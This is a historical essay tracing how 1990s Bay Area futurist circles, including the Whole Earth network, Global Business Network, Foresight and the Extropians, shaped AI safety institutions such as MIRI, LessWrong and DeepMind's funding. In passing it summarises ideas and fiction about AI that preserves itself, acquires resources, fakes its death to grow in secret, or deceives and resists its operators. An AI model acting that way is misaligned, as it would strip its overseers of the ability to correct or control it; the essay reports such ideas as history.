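# How 1990s Bay Area Futurist Networks Shaped Later Thinking About AI Risk

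## The futurist networks of the 1990s Bay Area

In the 1990s, several overlapping groups around San Francisco Bay regularly thought about the distant future. Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy, sold companies scenario planning, which means preparing for several contrasting, plausible futures instead of betting on one forecast. A looser crowd of writers, programmers and former hippies had gathered around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, its online forum the WELL and, from 1993, the magazine *Wired*. The Foresight Institute focused on one technology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules. The Extropians, mostly libertarians who communicated mainly through a magazine and an email list, looked forward to longer lives and better minds. The Long Now Foundation, the last of these groups to form, began in 1996 and asked people to take responsibility for the coming centuries and millennia.

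Much of the present interest in these circles comes from AI risk, the danger that very capable AI systems might escape human control and do catastrophic harm. AI risk became a field of research only after 2000, and some of the people who made it one had spent part of the 1990s on the Extropians' mailing list. Several of the field's ideas also resemble things people in the Bay Area circles were saying a decade earlier. Whether those ideas passed from one group to the other is harder to establish, and depends on who belonged to which group and when.

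### From the Whole Earth Catalog to Wired

The oldest circle grew out of Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*. In 1968 Brand, who had helped stage a psychedelic festival in San Francisco two years earlier, saw friends leaving the city to found communes and put together a guide to the tools they might need. Fred Turner, a communication scholar at Stanford, has written the standard history of what followed. Turner (2005), in *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy*, explains that the *Catalog* sold none of the goods it listed, but printed reviews, many by readers, and told people where to buy. The first edition listed 133 items, including Buckminster Fuller's books, a one-man sawmill and a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard calculator. Over the next four years the *Catalog* sold more than a million and a half copies. A quarterly grew out of its supplements and later became the *Whole Earth Review*.

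The WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link) brought this readership online. Larry Brilliant, whose company sold computer conferencing systems, wanted to test one on an existing community and thought Brand had such a community. Brilliant proposed posting the *Catalog* item by item for discussion, but Brand preferred to let users start their own topics. The service opened in 1985, by Turner's account, and charged an $8 subscription plus $2 an hour, when other systems charged $25 an hour.

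The WELL was never large. It had about 600 users in 1985 and about 6,600 in 1992, though Gresham College's *Stewart Brand*, a later profile, gives a figure of 11,000. In 1992 about seventy people wrote half of everything on it. But its managers gave free accounts to journalists, and staff from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Time* and *Business Week* logged on. Turner judges that this greatly increased the WELL's effect on how the public saw computer networks.

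Collaborations that began on the WELL also contributed to new organisations, including *Wired* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched *Wired* in San Francisco in 1993. Its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, had edited the *Whole Earth Review*.

### Global Business Network

Five people founded GBN in 1987, at Peter Schwartz's dining-room table in Berkeley. Samantha Culp tells the story in Whole Earth Redux's *Access to Cool*. Schwartz had run scenario planning at the oil company Shell, and Napier Collyns was another Shell veteran. Jay Ogilvy had directed a research programme on consumers' values at SRI, the Stanford Research Institute, where Schwartz had also worked. Lawrence Wilkinson was a financier and media producer. Brand was the fifth. (Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz*, a short biography, puts the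 founding in 1988.)

For a baseline fee of $25,000 a year, companies got training in scenarios, in-house reports, a book club whose titles Brand picked, a private conference on the WELL, and meetings with an invited circle of outside thinkers. These thinkers, the network members, received $2,500 a year. There were also field trips, including one to Costa Rica in 1988 that Brand described in the *Whole Earth Review*.

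The best-known portrait of the firm is Joel Garreau's "Conspiracy of Heretics", which *Wired* published in November 1994. Garreau counted about 90 network members and 55 corporate clients. GBN had explored military threats over the next thirty years for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, including the possibility of decades of peace. It had also worked on the future of women around the world for a vice chairman of L'Oréal, and on a possible collapse of the Californian economy for Pacific Gas and Electric. The article is good evidence of who belonged and what GBN offered, but its account of how much GBN mattered needs discounting because Garreau and Kelly, the magazine's executive editor, were both network members.

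Fifty-five clients at the baseline fee would bring in a little under $1.4 million a year. If all ninety members of the network drew the honorarium, they cost $225,000 in total, or the fees of nine clients. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* calls GBN a $4.5-million agency, so presumably most of its income came from projects and training on top of the membership fee. The same profile credits Schwartz and Collyns's old planning group with making Shell the only company to predict the 1973 oil crisis, but Schwartz did not take over scenario planning at Shell until 1982.

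In an early collaboration between the consultancy and the magazine, GBN put up a $5,500 travel budget in 1989, and the *Whole Earth Review* sent the writer Will Baker and a seventeen-year-old photographer through twelve countries in six weeks to ask teenagers what they valued. The trip produced a long article for the magazine and raw material for GBN to use with its clients. Baker called the premise "ridiculous on the face of it" in print. Whole Earth Redux interprets that candour as part of the appeal, since admitted doubts made the research look less like marketing.

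The actor Peter Coyote, an old friend of Brand's, accepted an invitation to join GBN but then withdrew because he felt like "window dressing" for the sale of expensive ideas to companies. In 1996, a contributor to Nettime, a mailing list for critics of internet culture, wrote that GBN existed to bring together "Net Brains", business brains and government brains, and asked whose interests it served.

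### Foresight, the Extropians and the Long Now

The engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, which made the case for molecular nanotechnology, meaning manufacturing by machines that place individual molecules and might copy themselves. Drexler thought such machines could bring enormous wealth and do enormous damage, and Foresight used conferences and publications to prepare people for both. By 2013, its mission statement also covered AI and biotechnology, according to SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute*.

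Max More, then a graduate student in philosophy, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine Extropy in Los Angeles in 1988. An email list and a small nonprofit, the Extropy Institute, followed in 1991. Bell coined the name as an opposite to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The Extropians were transhumanists: they held that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. More's "Extropian Principles", which first appeared in 1990 and which he kept revising, united the group. The 1993 version has five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last term comes from free-market economics and means order that arises from many separate choices with nobody in charge.

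By the third version, in 1998, "practical optimism" had replaced "dynamic optimism" and "open society" had replaced "spontaneous order". Both changes seem to soften the language. The Principles are still the closest any of the five circles came to a creed, and they make the Extropians easier to define than a group such as GBN, whose members had not committed to any shared principles.

Stewart Brand, the computer designer Danny Hillis and others founded the Long Now Foundation in 1996. They thought public life had become dangerously short-sighted, and to counter this they planned a clock that would run for ten thousand years. The foundation writes years with five digits, so its biography of Peter Schwartz gives the year Global Business Network (GBN) started as "01988".

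### Who belonged to what

Even a short list of names shows how far the circles overlapped. In the table, "member" means a member of GBN's outside network.

| Person | Tie to GBN | Ties elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart Brand | Co-founder, 1987 | Founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*; co-founded the WELL and Long Now |
| Peter Schwartz | Co-founder, 1987 | Wrote for *Wired* (1997); on Long Now's board |
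| Kevin Kelly | Member by 1994 | Edited *Whole Earth Review*; executive editor of *Wired* |
| Danny Hillis | Member by 1994 | Co-founded Long Now |
| Eric Drexler | Member by 1994 | Co-founded Foresight; debated in *Whole Earth Review* (1990) |
| Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems | Member by 1994 | Wrote for *Wired* (2000) |
| Jaron Lanier, virtual-reality pioneer | Member by 1994 | Spoke at Brand's 1998 conference on digital records |
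| Eric Hughes | Wrote for the newsletter, 1998 | Co-founded the cypherpunks (1992) |
| Vernor Vinge, novelist | On the member list of November 2010 | Spoke at Long Now (2007) |

Brand appears in almost all of these networks, and without him they would form several separate groups. Schwartz also linked GBN and Long Now. The board section of the foundation's website included a page about him, Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz*, which dates from between 1999 and 2005.

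Hughes is a more doubtful case. He was one of the cypherpunks, activists who wanted everyone to have strong cryptography. In 1998 he wrote an essay for GBN's newsletter, *Netview*, arguing that nobody can identify a person online unless that person cooperates. The note above the essay calls him "a long-time friend of GBN", which is a looser tie than membership, and one article does not show that the other cypherpunks were connected to GBN.

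Later lists can also mislead about who belonged to these networks in the 1990s. SourceWatch's *Global Business Network* reproduces the firm's member list as of November 2010, which includes Vinge, who gave the singularity its name. The list has more than 140 other names, while the firm had about ninety members in 1994. One of those names is Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay in 1995 and was probably not a member the year before. The 2010 list therefore does not establish that Vinge was a member in the 1990s. The same caution applies to the advisers Foresight named in 2013, including Brand and the cypherpunk John Gilmore.

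The Extropians seem to have had the weakest ties to the other networks. Their main link was to Foresight, because so many of their hopes depended on Drexler's machines. *Wired* ran Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians" in October 1994, one issue before Garreau's piece on GBN. But anyone with an email address could argue with the Extropians for free, whereas a GBN client paid $25,000 for an introduction to remarkable people.

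The Bay Area was a base and meeting place for these networks, but the label can mislead because many of the people involved lived elsewhere. The WELL's computer was in Sausalito, *Wired* and Long Now had San Francisco addresses, and GBN worked from Emeryville. *Extropy*, however, was a Los Angeles magazine before it had any presence in the Bay Area. The Extropians held their first conference in Sunnyvale in 1994, but many people on their email list lived elsewhere, and Anders Sandberg, one of its prolific contributors, wrote from Stockholm. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Among GBN's members, Brian Eno was English and William Gibson lived in Vancouver. GBN's calendar for the second half of 1998 had meetings in Windsor, Sydney, Las Vegas and Los Angeles, and seminars in Wellington, Rio de Janeiro and Amsterdam.

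### How the networks worked

Turner explains their influence through what he calls the network forum. In his 2006 book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, which expanded on the WELL article, he describes a forum as any place, on paper, online or in a hotel, where someone gathers members of several separate communities and lets them work together. Brand repeatedly created such forums. The people in a forum develop a shared vocabulary, which leads to shared beliefs about what computers are for, and they take both back to their own firms, newspapers and agencies. "Virtual community" and "electronic frontier" are two of the phrases that spread this way.

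Turner built the idea from two older ones in the study of science. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer had noticed that specialists in a museum could cooperate around an object, such as a map, that meant something different to each of them. Peter Galison had described physics laboratories as trading zones, where specialists from neighbouring fields work out a simplified common language. According to Turner, the *Catalog* worked in both ways. Readers could gather around it without leaving their own groups, and new groups formed inside it.

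Turner's account is useful here for its treatment of reputation. On the WELL, a good post could lead to paid work. A *San Francisco Chronicle* columnist noticed the posts of Reva Basch, a freelance researcher, and hired Basch and several other members to fill in during a holiday. One of the resulting pieces led to a regular magazine column. Writers in this circle also won journalism prizes for reporting on communities they had themselves assembled, although conventional journalism keeps reporter and source apart. Turner shows that the people *Wired* held up as the new digital elite included WELL members, members of GBN and founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all from the network that had helped to create the magazine.

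GBN's 1998 newsletter, *Netview*, shows people in the network promoting one another's work. Schwartz spoke in Washington on the politics of the "long boom", a forecast of twenty-five years of growth that he had co-written for *Wired*, at an event sponsored by *Wired*, a political website and GBN. GBN gave a party for a book by its member Esther Dyson. Brand organised a conference in Los Angeles on the decay of digital records, with Hillis, Kelly, Eno, Lanier and the novelist Bruce Sterling on the panel, and *Netview* quoted an admiring review from *Wired*'s website. All of this was done openly, and most professions do something similar, but ten favourable mentions of an idea in these circles may amount to two or three independent opinions.

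Turner's history covers the public image of computers and ends in 1998, so it cannot show where ideas about AI came from. It does suggest how an idea could spread without one person teaching it to another, which makes such ideas harder to trace.

### Contact, debt and resemblance

There are three kinds of evidence that one group inherited something from another, and they differ in strength. Documented contact shows that people met or shared a venue, such as a member list, conference panel or magazine issue. A stated debt, in which a later thinker says where an idea came from, is better evidence about ideas. Resemblance shows only that two ideas are alike.

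The *Catalog*'s influence on the WELL is documented. In 1993 Kelly listed the design goals the WELL's team had started with, and one was a community that "reflected the nature of Whole Earth publications". The *Catalog* also resembles Extropian thought. Its motto, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it," would fit among the Extropian Principles, and its complaint about power exercised through government, big business, formal education and the church would please most libertarians. But More could have got such ideas from Brand, Ayn Rand, free-market economists or science fiction, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which.

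Drexler's relation to the Whole Earth circle is an easy case for testing all three grades. Contact is certain, since issue 67 of the *Whole Earth Review* (1990) carried a four-part debate on nanotechnology between Drexler and the writer Simson Garfinkel, along with Steven Levy's report on the first nanotechnology conference, an essay by Brand and a piece on the WELL's fifth birthday. Four years later Drexler was on GBN's list. The dates settle part of the direction of influence. Drexler cannot have got nanotechnology from GBN, because *Engines of Creation* and Foresight both date from 1986, before GBN existed. If the idea passed between them, it went from Drexler to GBN. Brand's foreword to *Unbounding the Future*, the 1991 book on nanotechnology by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, is close to a stated debt.

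Resemblance between GBN and Foresight would have added nothing, and on its own might have misled, since a reader who knew only that both discussed technological upheaval could easily have guessed the direction of influence wrong. Evidence of contact doesn't establish agreement either. Garfinkel's half of the debate was a critique, so the same issue that proves Drexler took part also proves that someone there argued against him.

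## How people, money and ideas reached AI safety, and what came from elsewhere

The best-documented route from the 1990s circles into AI safety, the field that tries to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm, starts on the Extropians' mailing list. About 2,000 authors sent 130,000 messages to the list over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page introducing a searchable copy of the archive. The page repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI.

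Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson each later started an institution or a website that AI safety developed around. Their presence on the list counts as documented contact, but it doesn't show that they got their ideas there, because people who already cared about superhuman machines had few other places to discuss them in the 1990s.

### From the Extropians' list to the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's own path is the easiest to follow. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. In April 1999 he announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list". Few other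 links in this history have evidence as good as this direct acknowledgment.

The new list owed a debt to the Extropian community, but its founder, Yudkowsky, was partly leaving that community. He complained that the Extropians seldom discussed what to do now, that none of them had the resources to act, and that too many of their posts were low quality. He therefore wanted the new list to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers", and not only enthusiasts with no money and plenty of spare time.

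Another mailing list, SL4, began on 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how strange a future technology a person could discuss calmly. According to a participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, SL4 split from the Extropians, and its biggest subject was artificial general intelligence, a machine as broadly capable as a person. The split was friendly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a notice from 2002 or earlier, Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for lending its chat server.

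On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Atkinses provided its first funding. Ten weeks before the founding, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had "rushed out" a design paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in time for a Foresight gathering. So the Extropians and Foresight both had some part in the institute's first year, with the Extropians playing the larger one.

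Until 2006, the institute's declared mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, where friendly meant benevolent towards humanity. It later turned from trying to build such a machine to studying the dangers of one. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI as a threat to humanity's survival, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) could not establish exactly when this change happened, but they date the institute's current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to 2012.

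### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Within seven years of asking for an internet tycoon, Yudkowsky had the support of Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal, sold it to eBay in 2002, and started a hedge fund called Clarium Capital. An archived copy of Wikipedia's article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), dates the institute's move from Atlanta to Silicon Valley to early 2005. In February 2006 the institute completed a $200,000 fundraising drive in which Thiel, by then one of its advisers, matched donations up to $100,000.

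The closest thing to an explanation of Thiel's interest from the time comes from Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, had given the impression that Emerson alone had brought Thiel in. Emerson wrote to correct this, explaining that Thiel had joined partly because he admired the institute's aims and, above all, Yudkowsky's work. Emerson had reason to praise his own institute, but the correction is more believable because he was giving up credit for recruiting a large donor. It doesn't establish who introduced Thiel to Yudkowsky, or when.

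Foresight is a natural candidate for the link between Thiel and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky spoke at a Foresight gathering in 2003, according to *Singularity Institute*, and the Fight Aging! post compared the Singularity Institute with Foresight in its ability to bring "interest and investment" into a new field. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) mentions Foresight's Christine Peterson among the people interviewed in a video for another Thiel-backed appeal, a $400,000 matching challenge. Thiel also supported Foresight directly. A Foresight Institute page reproduces a report of a Thiel Foundation fundraiser that presented Foresight to donors alongside the Seasteading Institute, which promotes permanent settlements at sea. This evidence shows that Foresight, Thiel and the Singularity Institute moved in the same circles, but it fits Thiel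 finding Yudkowsky through Foresight about as well as it fits Thiel finding Foresight through Yudkowsky.

Thiel supplied between a third and a half of the institute's income in the year before February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff. The notes that Karnofsky (2011) published put that income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel, and expenses at about $500,000 a year. Without Thiel's gift, the institute would have taken in at most $450,000, which would not have covered its costs.

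The Singularity Summits put these people on one stage, starting at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) circulated to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed thirteen speakers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave the keynote. Five of the thirteen had well-established ties to the 1990s circles. Drexler and Peterson came from Foresight, and Max More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky from the Extropians' list. Thiel moderated with Emerson, and Clarium was a co-sponsor. Not all the speakers were believers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was to ask how likely it was that a network of superminds would eclipse humanity, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben was to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D projection.

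Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel. In 2006, Emerson insisted that the event belonged to Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and that MIRI was only a co-sponsor. MIRI's later version probably reflects who ran the series afterwards.

By the second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, the institute was plainly in charge. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) announced 17 speakers and a price of $50. The speakers now included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Thiel was master of ceremonies and held the launch party at his home, with perhaps a hundred guests according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. Another speaker, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, published "The Basic AI Drives" the following year. The paper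 argued that almost any goal-seeking AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, and it became one of the field's standard references. The Summit cannot have given Omohundro the expertise to write it.

### Bostrom, Hanson and LessWrong

Bostrom took a more academic path. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, a membership organisation that promoted the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities. Bostrom published the paper "How long before superintelligence?" the same year, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Burden and colleagues write that FHI studied threats to human existence from advanced AI, among other large questions about humanity's prospects.

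The Oxford and Californian groups stayed in touch. A student chapter of the World Transhumanist Association, which two Stanford freshmen had started in 2004, co-sponsored the 2006 Summit. Bostrom spoke there about whether superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. Nanotechnology was Foresight's main subject, and Bostrom was by then the head of FHI, which had been founded at Oxford the year before. But he had trained as an academic philosopher in London, and some of his interest in extinction came from philosophy, so FHI had at least two sources, the futurist networks and academic philosophy.

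Hanson, the third member of the group, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it at length, and the *Timeline of AI safety* treats those posts as the origin of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky opened in 2009. The same writers carried the ideas from one site to the next, which is much better evidence of influence than contact alone.

Many of Yudkowsky's posts were about how to reason well and had little about AI. They helped with recruitment. In 2011 he was reworking them into two books. The institute was also housing a group of visiting fellows that year, at a cost of about $15,000 a month. Staff told Karnofsky that donations had almost covered the cost of the fellows' programme. They also said that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going round the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas.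 Tallinn found none and became a donor.

Karnofsky was less impressed with the institute. He accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he saw few achievements showing that it had the right people, and he noticed that famous guests at the Summits seldom endorsed its mission. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would be worth the money, and the institute's staff said they agreed with him on this point.

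### DeepMind meets its investor

The Summits' most consequential introduction came in 2010. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, all living in Britain, wanted to build artificial general intelligence when few investors cared about AI. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of their company, DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

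*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), an earlier *New York Times* history based on more than 80 interviews, also reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. It describes Hassabis seeing a chessboard at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house and using it for the opening he had spent a year preparing. Thiel and his venture capital firm became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

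This contact is unusually useful because money changed hands as a result, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind's founders shared the beliefs of the Summit crowd. A second review of Mallaby's book, on LessWrong, quotes the judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis did assume that a single project would give the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded site, like the Manhattan Project or the space station in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. Metz and colleagues, however, write that all three founders had a connection with Yudkowsky. Both descriptions can be true if the founders found Yudkowsky's network useful but only some of its arguments convincing.

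DeepMind is linked to the founding of OpenAI and, through it, Anthropic. About two years after the first investment, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would let people escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis answered that superintelligent machines might follow them there. Musk invested. Google then bought DeepMind for $650 million. Metz and colleagues write that Musk helped start OpenAI in late 2015 because he was angry at losing DeepMind and had quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether machines would destroy humanity. Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher with ties to effective altruism (described below), left with about fifteen others to found Anthropic in 2021.

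Each step in that sequence has some evidence behind it, but the influence of the 1990s networks weakens along the way. Thiel's £1.4 million was a tiny fraction of what Google paid for DeepMind four years later. Tallinn's fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1%, as he pointed out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, though some accounts present him as an original backer.

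Thiel's own involvement did not last. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, as *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* records, and the *Timeline of AI safety* dates his last donation in the area to 2015. By September 2025 he was lecturing on the Antichrist. According to recordings reported by Gizmodo, he expected the Antichrist to be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

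### The thin line from Global Business Network

There is no comparable link between GBN and AI safety. None of GBN's five founders was among the speakers announced for the Summits of 2006 or 2007, and none founded any of the organisations described above. Two professional futurists, Paul Saffo and Jamais Cascio, spoke in 2007, but the programme listed Saffo as a technology forecaster at Stanford and Cascio as a co-founder of the website WorldChanging. People like them might be a starting point for finding GBN alumni who took the firm's methods into AI safety, though speaking once at a conference does not amount to joining a research field.

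Some members of GBN's outside network did matter to AI safety. Drexler is the clearest case, because he later wrote about it. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI consists of many separate services that each do a bounded task, rather than one general agent. Burden and colleagues discuss the model as a serious challenge to the field's early assumptions. Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* article and Vinge's 1993 essay also appear in most histories of the subject. But Drexler's ideas were older than GBN, and Vinge had coined the term "singularity" in 1983, by Reason's account, four years before the firm opened. GBN invited people who were already known for their ideas, so its member list is better evidence of its taste than of its influence.

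Brand's magazine has a better claim to have influenced AI safety than his consultancy does. The *Whole Earth Review* published Vinge's 1993 essay, which Burden and colleagues credit with popularizing the word "singularity". The Whole Earth circle therefore has a documented place in the field's reading list, though as a publisher rather than an author.

### Older and separate sources

The worry about machines slipping out of control is much older than these circles. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden and colleagues point out that Vinge drew heavily on Good.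 So one of the ideas most closely associated with 1990s California had come from Britain, through published work that people outside these circles could also read.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had raised a related difficulty in 1960, that people might start a machine with a badly described goal and be unable to stop it in time. The *Timeline of AI safety* cites two later comparisons between Wiener and the present field. In 2013 Jonah Sinick noticed similarities between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking, but this shows only a resemblance. The second comparison is stronger evidence. In 2016 Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that "we still have not solved it". Russell, a leading academic computer scientist, was acknowledging Wiener directly, with no need for the Extropians as a link.

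Other writers developed similar ideas independently. In Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), the computer scientist Edward Fredkin discussed how hard it would be to control machines smarter than people and to match their goals with ours. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a computer program improves its own intelligence, seeks resources, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret.

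AI safety also drew on Cold War thinking. Nuclear weapons led scientists and strategists to routinely discuss how civilisation might end, deliberately or by accident, and some writers soon included computers among the dangers. Cecil Maxwell argued in 1966 that the major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to nations that had done so. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, the American and Soviet defence computers join forces and humans try too late to regain control. GBN's method also came from nuclear strategy, since scenario planning at Shell grew out of techniques that Herman Kahn had developed at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. Some similarities between GBN's thinking and that of AI safety may therefore come from their shared origins in nuclear strategy.

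Philosophy also contributed. John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed the ways humanity might die out and defended the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of all human births that humanity may not last much longer. Bostrom's doctoral research in London was on this kind of reasoning, and his later work on existential risk cites Leslie, an influence from outside the Bay Area. The Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote *Our Final Century* (2003), placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. He still went on to co-found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Singularity Institute's arguments had persuaded another co-founder, Tallinn.

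Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, also had separate beginnings. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009 to encourage people to donate to fight poverty. Karnofsky and a colleague had founded GiveWell, with similar interests, in New York two years earlier. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) makes the strong claim that rationalism, cryptocurrency, effective altruism and modern thinking about AI all descend from the Extropians' list. Metz and colleagues come close to this claim when they describe Yudkowsky's community as people who called themselves rationalists or, later, effective altruists. The claim is sound for rationalism, since Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, says he came from that list. It seems wrong about how effective altruism began but right about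 what happened next, when the two groups mixed and many effective altruists came to think AI mattered more than poverty.

Karnofsky's career shows how that mixing changed the funding of AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and that he later led, made AI safety a focus in 2016. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, fifteen times what Thiel had given in the year before Karnofsky's interview. It also gave OpenAI $30 million.

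Academic machine learning came from elsewhere again. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy, and Google hired them after an auction that reached $44 million. Burden and colleagues start the field's third period soon after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), when deep learning gave researchers real systems to experiment on. They describe four leading lines of research:

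- iterated amplification, which breaks a task into pieces small enough for people to check
- debate, which sets two models arguing in front of a human judge
- interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network
- embedded agency, which seeks a mathematical theory of how an AI relates to the world it is part of

Only embedded agency is a MIRI programme, and Burden and colleagues doubt that it can produce useful results in time if present methods lead fairly directly to superintelligence. The other three depend on tools that machine learning researchers had to develop first.

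Their history has its own slant. It goes straight from Vinge and Kurzweil to the Singularity Institute, omitting the Extropians and Foresight. It also leaves out machine ethics, which had its own name by 1987 and its own academic symposium in 2005. Because it follows the arguments that later researchers cite, it explains well how those arguments developed but covers little of the settings in which people first made them.

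### What would exist without the 1990s networks

It seems very likely that people would still worry about losing control of AI if the Extropians had never started a mailing list and nobody had founded Foresight. The best evidence is *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, which discussed the danger at some length. MIRI later wrote on its blog that Posner's analysis was apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though MIRI had more reason than most to claim priority. Posner feared that machines would become self-aware and rethink their goals, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared a machine that faithfully pursued the wrong goal. People could also have rediscovered the ideas of Good, Wiener and Fredkin.

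Much of the technical work would probably exist too. Neural networks don't come with explanations of their outputs or guarantees about their behavior, so anyone who wants to rely on them needs tests and some way to look inside. Burden and colleagues cite this opacity as a reason for safety benchmarks, and a company unfamiliar with the idea of the singularity would face the same pressures. But the people doing the work and its timing might have been different. Several of the people who took up these problems in the 2010s came through effective altruism or LessWrong. Without those communities, more of the early work might have focused on ordinary reliability and less on systems that deceive or resist their operators.

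MIRI and LessWrong almost certainly would not exist without the Extropians. Their founder acknowledged the Extropians as a parent, and MIRI's accounts show that it could not have covered its expenses in 2010 without one donor from the same milieu. The answer is less certain for FHI. Bostrom had Leslie's work, the doomsday argument and an academic training to draw on, so an Oxford institute on human extinction seems possible without the Extropians. It is less clear whether that institute would have made AI one of its top priorities.

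DeepMind may be the most important uncertain case. Hassabis wanted to build general intelligence before he met Thiel, and was determined enough to spend a year preparing for a single conversation with him. He might well have found money elsewhere, particularly after 2012, when large companies began to compete for researchers. But if DeepMind had started later, it might not have gained an early lead or sold to Google on the terms its founders got, and Musk might not have had a lost investment to resent. OpenAI might then have had a different origin, or never existed. If this reasoning is right, the 1990s networks affected who built advanced AI more than whether anyone built it.

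The hardest problem for any such estimate is selection. The Extropians' list attracted people who were already interested in superhuman machines, and one SL4 member guesses in his memoir that he arrived through a link on the technology news site Slashdot, looking for something about nanobots or frozen bodies. Without the list, some of these people would have met on another one. On that view, the networks mostly brought the field's founders together sooner, possibly by many years. The Singularity Institute opened twelve years before deep learning took off and twenty-two before ChatGPT, and without something like it, sustained work on AI as a threat to human survival might have begun only when AI systems became impressive. Burden and colleagues, writing in 2023, still counted only hundreds of people working on that threat. They did not break the number down by where those people had come from,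 and that breakdown would do most to show how much of the field the 1990s networks had recruited.

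## The singularity and the ten-thousand-year clock

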